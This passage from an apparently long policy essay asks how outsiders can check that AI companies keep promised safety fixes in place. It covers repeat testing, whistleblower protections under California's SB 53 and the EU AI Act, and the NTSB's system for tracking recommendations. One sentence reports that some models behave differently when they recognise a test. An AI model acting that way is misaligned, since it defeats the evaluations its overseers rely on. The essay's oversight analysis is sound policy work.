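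A test that finds no failures proves much less than one that finds a failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal today may get an answer tomorrow. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* independent trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Someone who sends 300 prompts and gets only refusals can therefore rule out a failure rate much above 1%. On a service that receives a million such requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures daily.

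The calculation also assumes that the prompts resemble what users send. Once a tester has published a prompt, the company can block its wording or train the model to refuse it. A careful tester would repeat the original prompts to check the known failure, then use new, unpublished ones to test whether the fix extends beyond them.

Outside testers usually can't tell what the company changed, either. It may have retrained the model, added a hidden instruction, or put a filter between the model and the user. All three can produce the same refusal, but they fail in different ways. A company can switch off a filter without touching the model, and another app running the same model may never have had it. Retraining is harder to undo deliberately, but its effect may weaken when the company trains the model again for another purpose. Testers therefore have to repeat the test on each product and after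 each update. Vehicle regulators face a similar problem with software recalls, but they can at least watch what the car does on the road.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among three reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough. The others are that some of the most serious risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that safety often depends on the procedures around the model. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside the companies, but it is right about repairs like the 30-minute rule, which nobody can test by prompting ChatGPT.

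Incident databases can preserve test results so that someone can repeat the tests years later, but the best records are inside the companies. McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. If companies follow this advice, each fix will have a written requirement, which an employee or an embedded evaluator could compare with what the engineers built, but which outsiders would not be meant to see.

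### Employees who speak up

An employee may be the only person who knows that a safeguard is no longer in place. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and they are among the people best placed to notice. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

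A promised repair's legal status therefore affects who can safely report its removal. If the 30-minute rule were in OpenAI's published framework, an employee on the safety team would be protected when reporting a breach. If the rule appeared only in a blog post, the employee would be protected only if they believed that dropping it created a catastrophic danger. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who tell a journalist.

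Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company has to give an employee who files a report monthly updates on its investigation and response, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. Few rules about AI incidents come this close to requiring someone to follow up on a repair, though the updates go to one employee, who may not be free to pass them on.

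In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example after authorities have failed to act on a report. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a discussion among 36 experts in December 2025. It includes a proposal that legislators go further by protecting people who report foreseeable harms, not just past ones, and by voiding any non-disclosure agreement used to keep such a report from the authorities.

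### How accident investigators track their advice

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, but it can't make anyone adopt them. It relies on following up in public:

1. The board addresses each recommendation to a named recipient, such as a regulator, a manufacturer or an airline.
2. If the recipient is the Transportation Department, the law requires a written reply within 90 days. The department must state whether it will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable for anything it accepts and reasons for anything it refuses. The board asks other recipients to reply within the same period, but they have no such duty.
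3. The board judges the reply and gives the recommendation a public status, such as "Open—Acceptable Response" or "Open—Unacceptable Response".
4. It closes the recommendation only when it is satisfied with the action taken, decides that the recipient won't act, or finds that events have overtaken the advice. The final status records which.

Since 1967 the board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations, and it puts the acceptance rate at over 80%, which is impressive for an agency that can't enforce them. But the rate covers only closed recommendations, not those still waiting for action, and it doesn't measure how quickly the recommendations were carried out. For example, the board began calling for automatic systems to prevent train collisions after a 1969 crash in Connecticut. Congress required them in 2008, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

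A determined company can also ignore the board. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers restrict their driver assistance systems to the conditions the systems were designed for. Five replied, but Tesla still hadn't formally answered in October 2021, when the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained in a letter to Elon Musk. Tesla's silence was easy to see in the public record, but only the road safety regulator, which can order recalls, got Tesla to change Autopilot.

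### What an AI version would need

The public status is the easiest part to copy. An investigator of AI incidents could list each promised repair with its exact wording, the company's latest reply and a judgement on whether the company had carried it out. Much of this could be published even when companies insist on secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence but still let METR publish its main conclusions, and an investigator could likewise publish a repair's status without the confidential evidence behind it.

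The duty to reply would have to cover companies. The NTSB often needs only the Transportation Department to have this duty, because the department's agencies can regulate airlines, railways and carmakers. No American agency has comparable authority over frontier AI developers, so a duty limited to officials would not cover the people who can make the repair.

An AI investigator would also need a legal right of access to logs, models and witnesses, since an invited evaluator can lose access by asking unwelcome questions. Companies would surely resist handing over frank accounts that a claimant's lawyer could use. American law partly solves this problem for transport by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, though claimants can still gather the facts themselves. McGregor wants AI to develop the blameless reporting culture that made aviation safer, and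 a rule like the NTSB's might help.

Aviation offers less guidance on how long to keep checking a fix. Removing a safety system installed along railway tracks is expensive and obvious, but a software safeguard can be removed quietly and at little expense. Labeling a software fix "closed" would therefore be risky, and the investigator would do better to set a date for the next check.

Several current proposals contain some of these parts. GovAI recommends independent investigations, with someone following up on the repair, and this is the closest of the proposals to the NTSB's system. In a discussion summarised by The Future Society, participants suggested that third parties carry out periodic "health checks" after a system's release. They did not decide whether a disclosure should automatically have regulatory consequences or only add to the evidence.

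H.R. 9333, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path to reporting them to the federal government, starting with voluntary steps. McGregor expects a hard political fight over the bill's terms and thresholds, and advises governments to start with security incidents, because companies and officials are already used to sharing information about them. The Hugging Face break-in would count as a security incident. A chatbot harming a child generally wouldn't, so families like the Raines would still have to rely on the courts to find out whether a company had kept its repairs in place.
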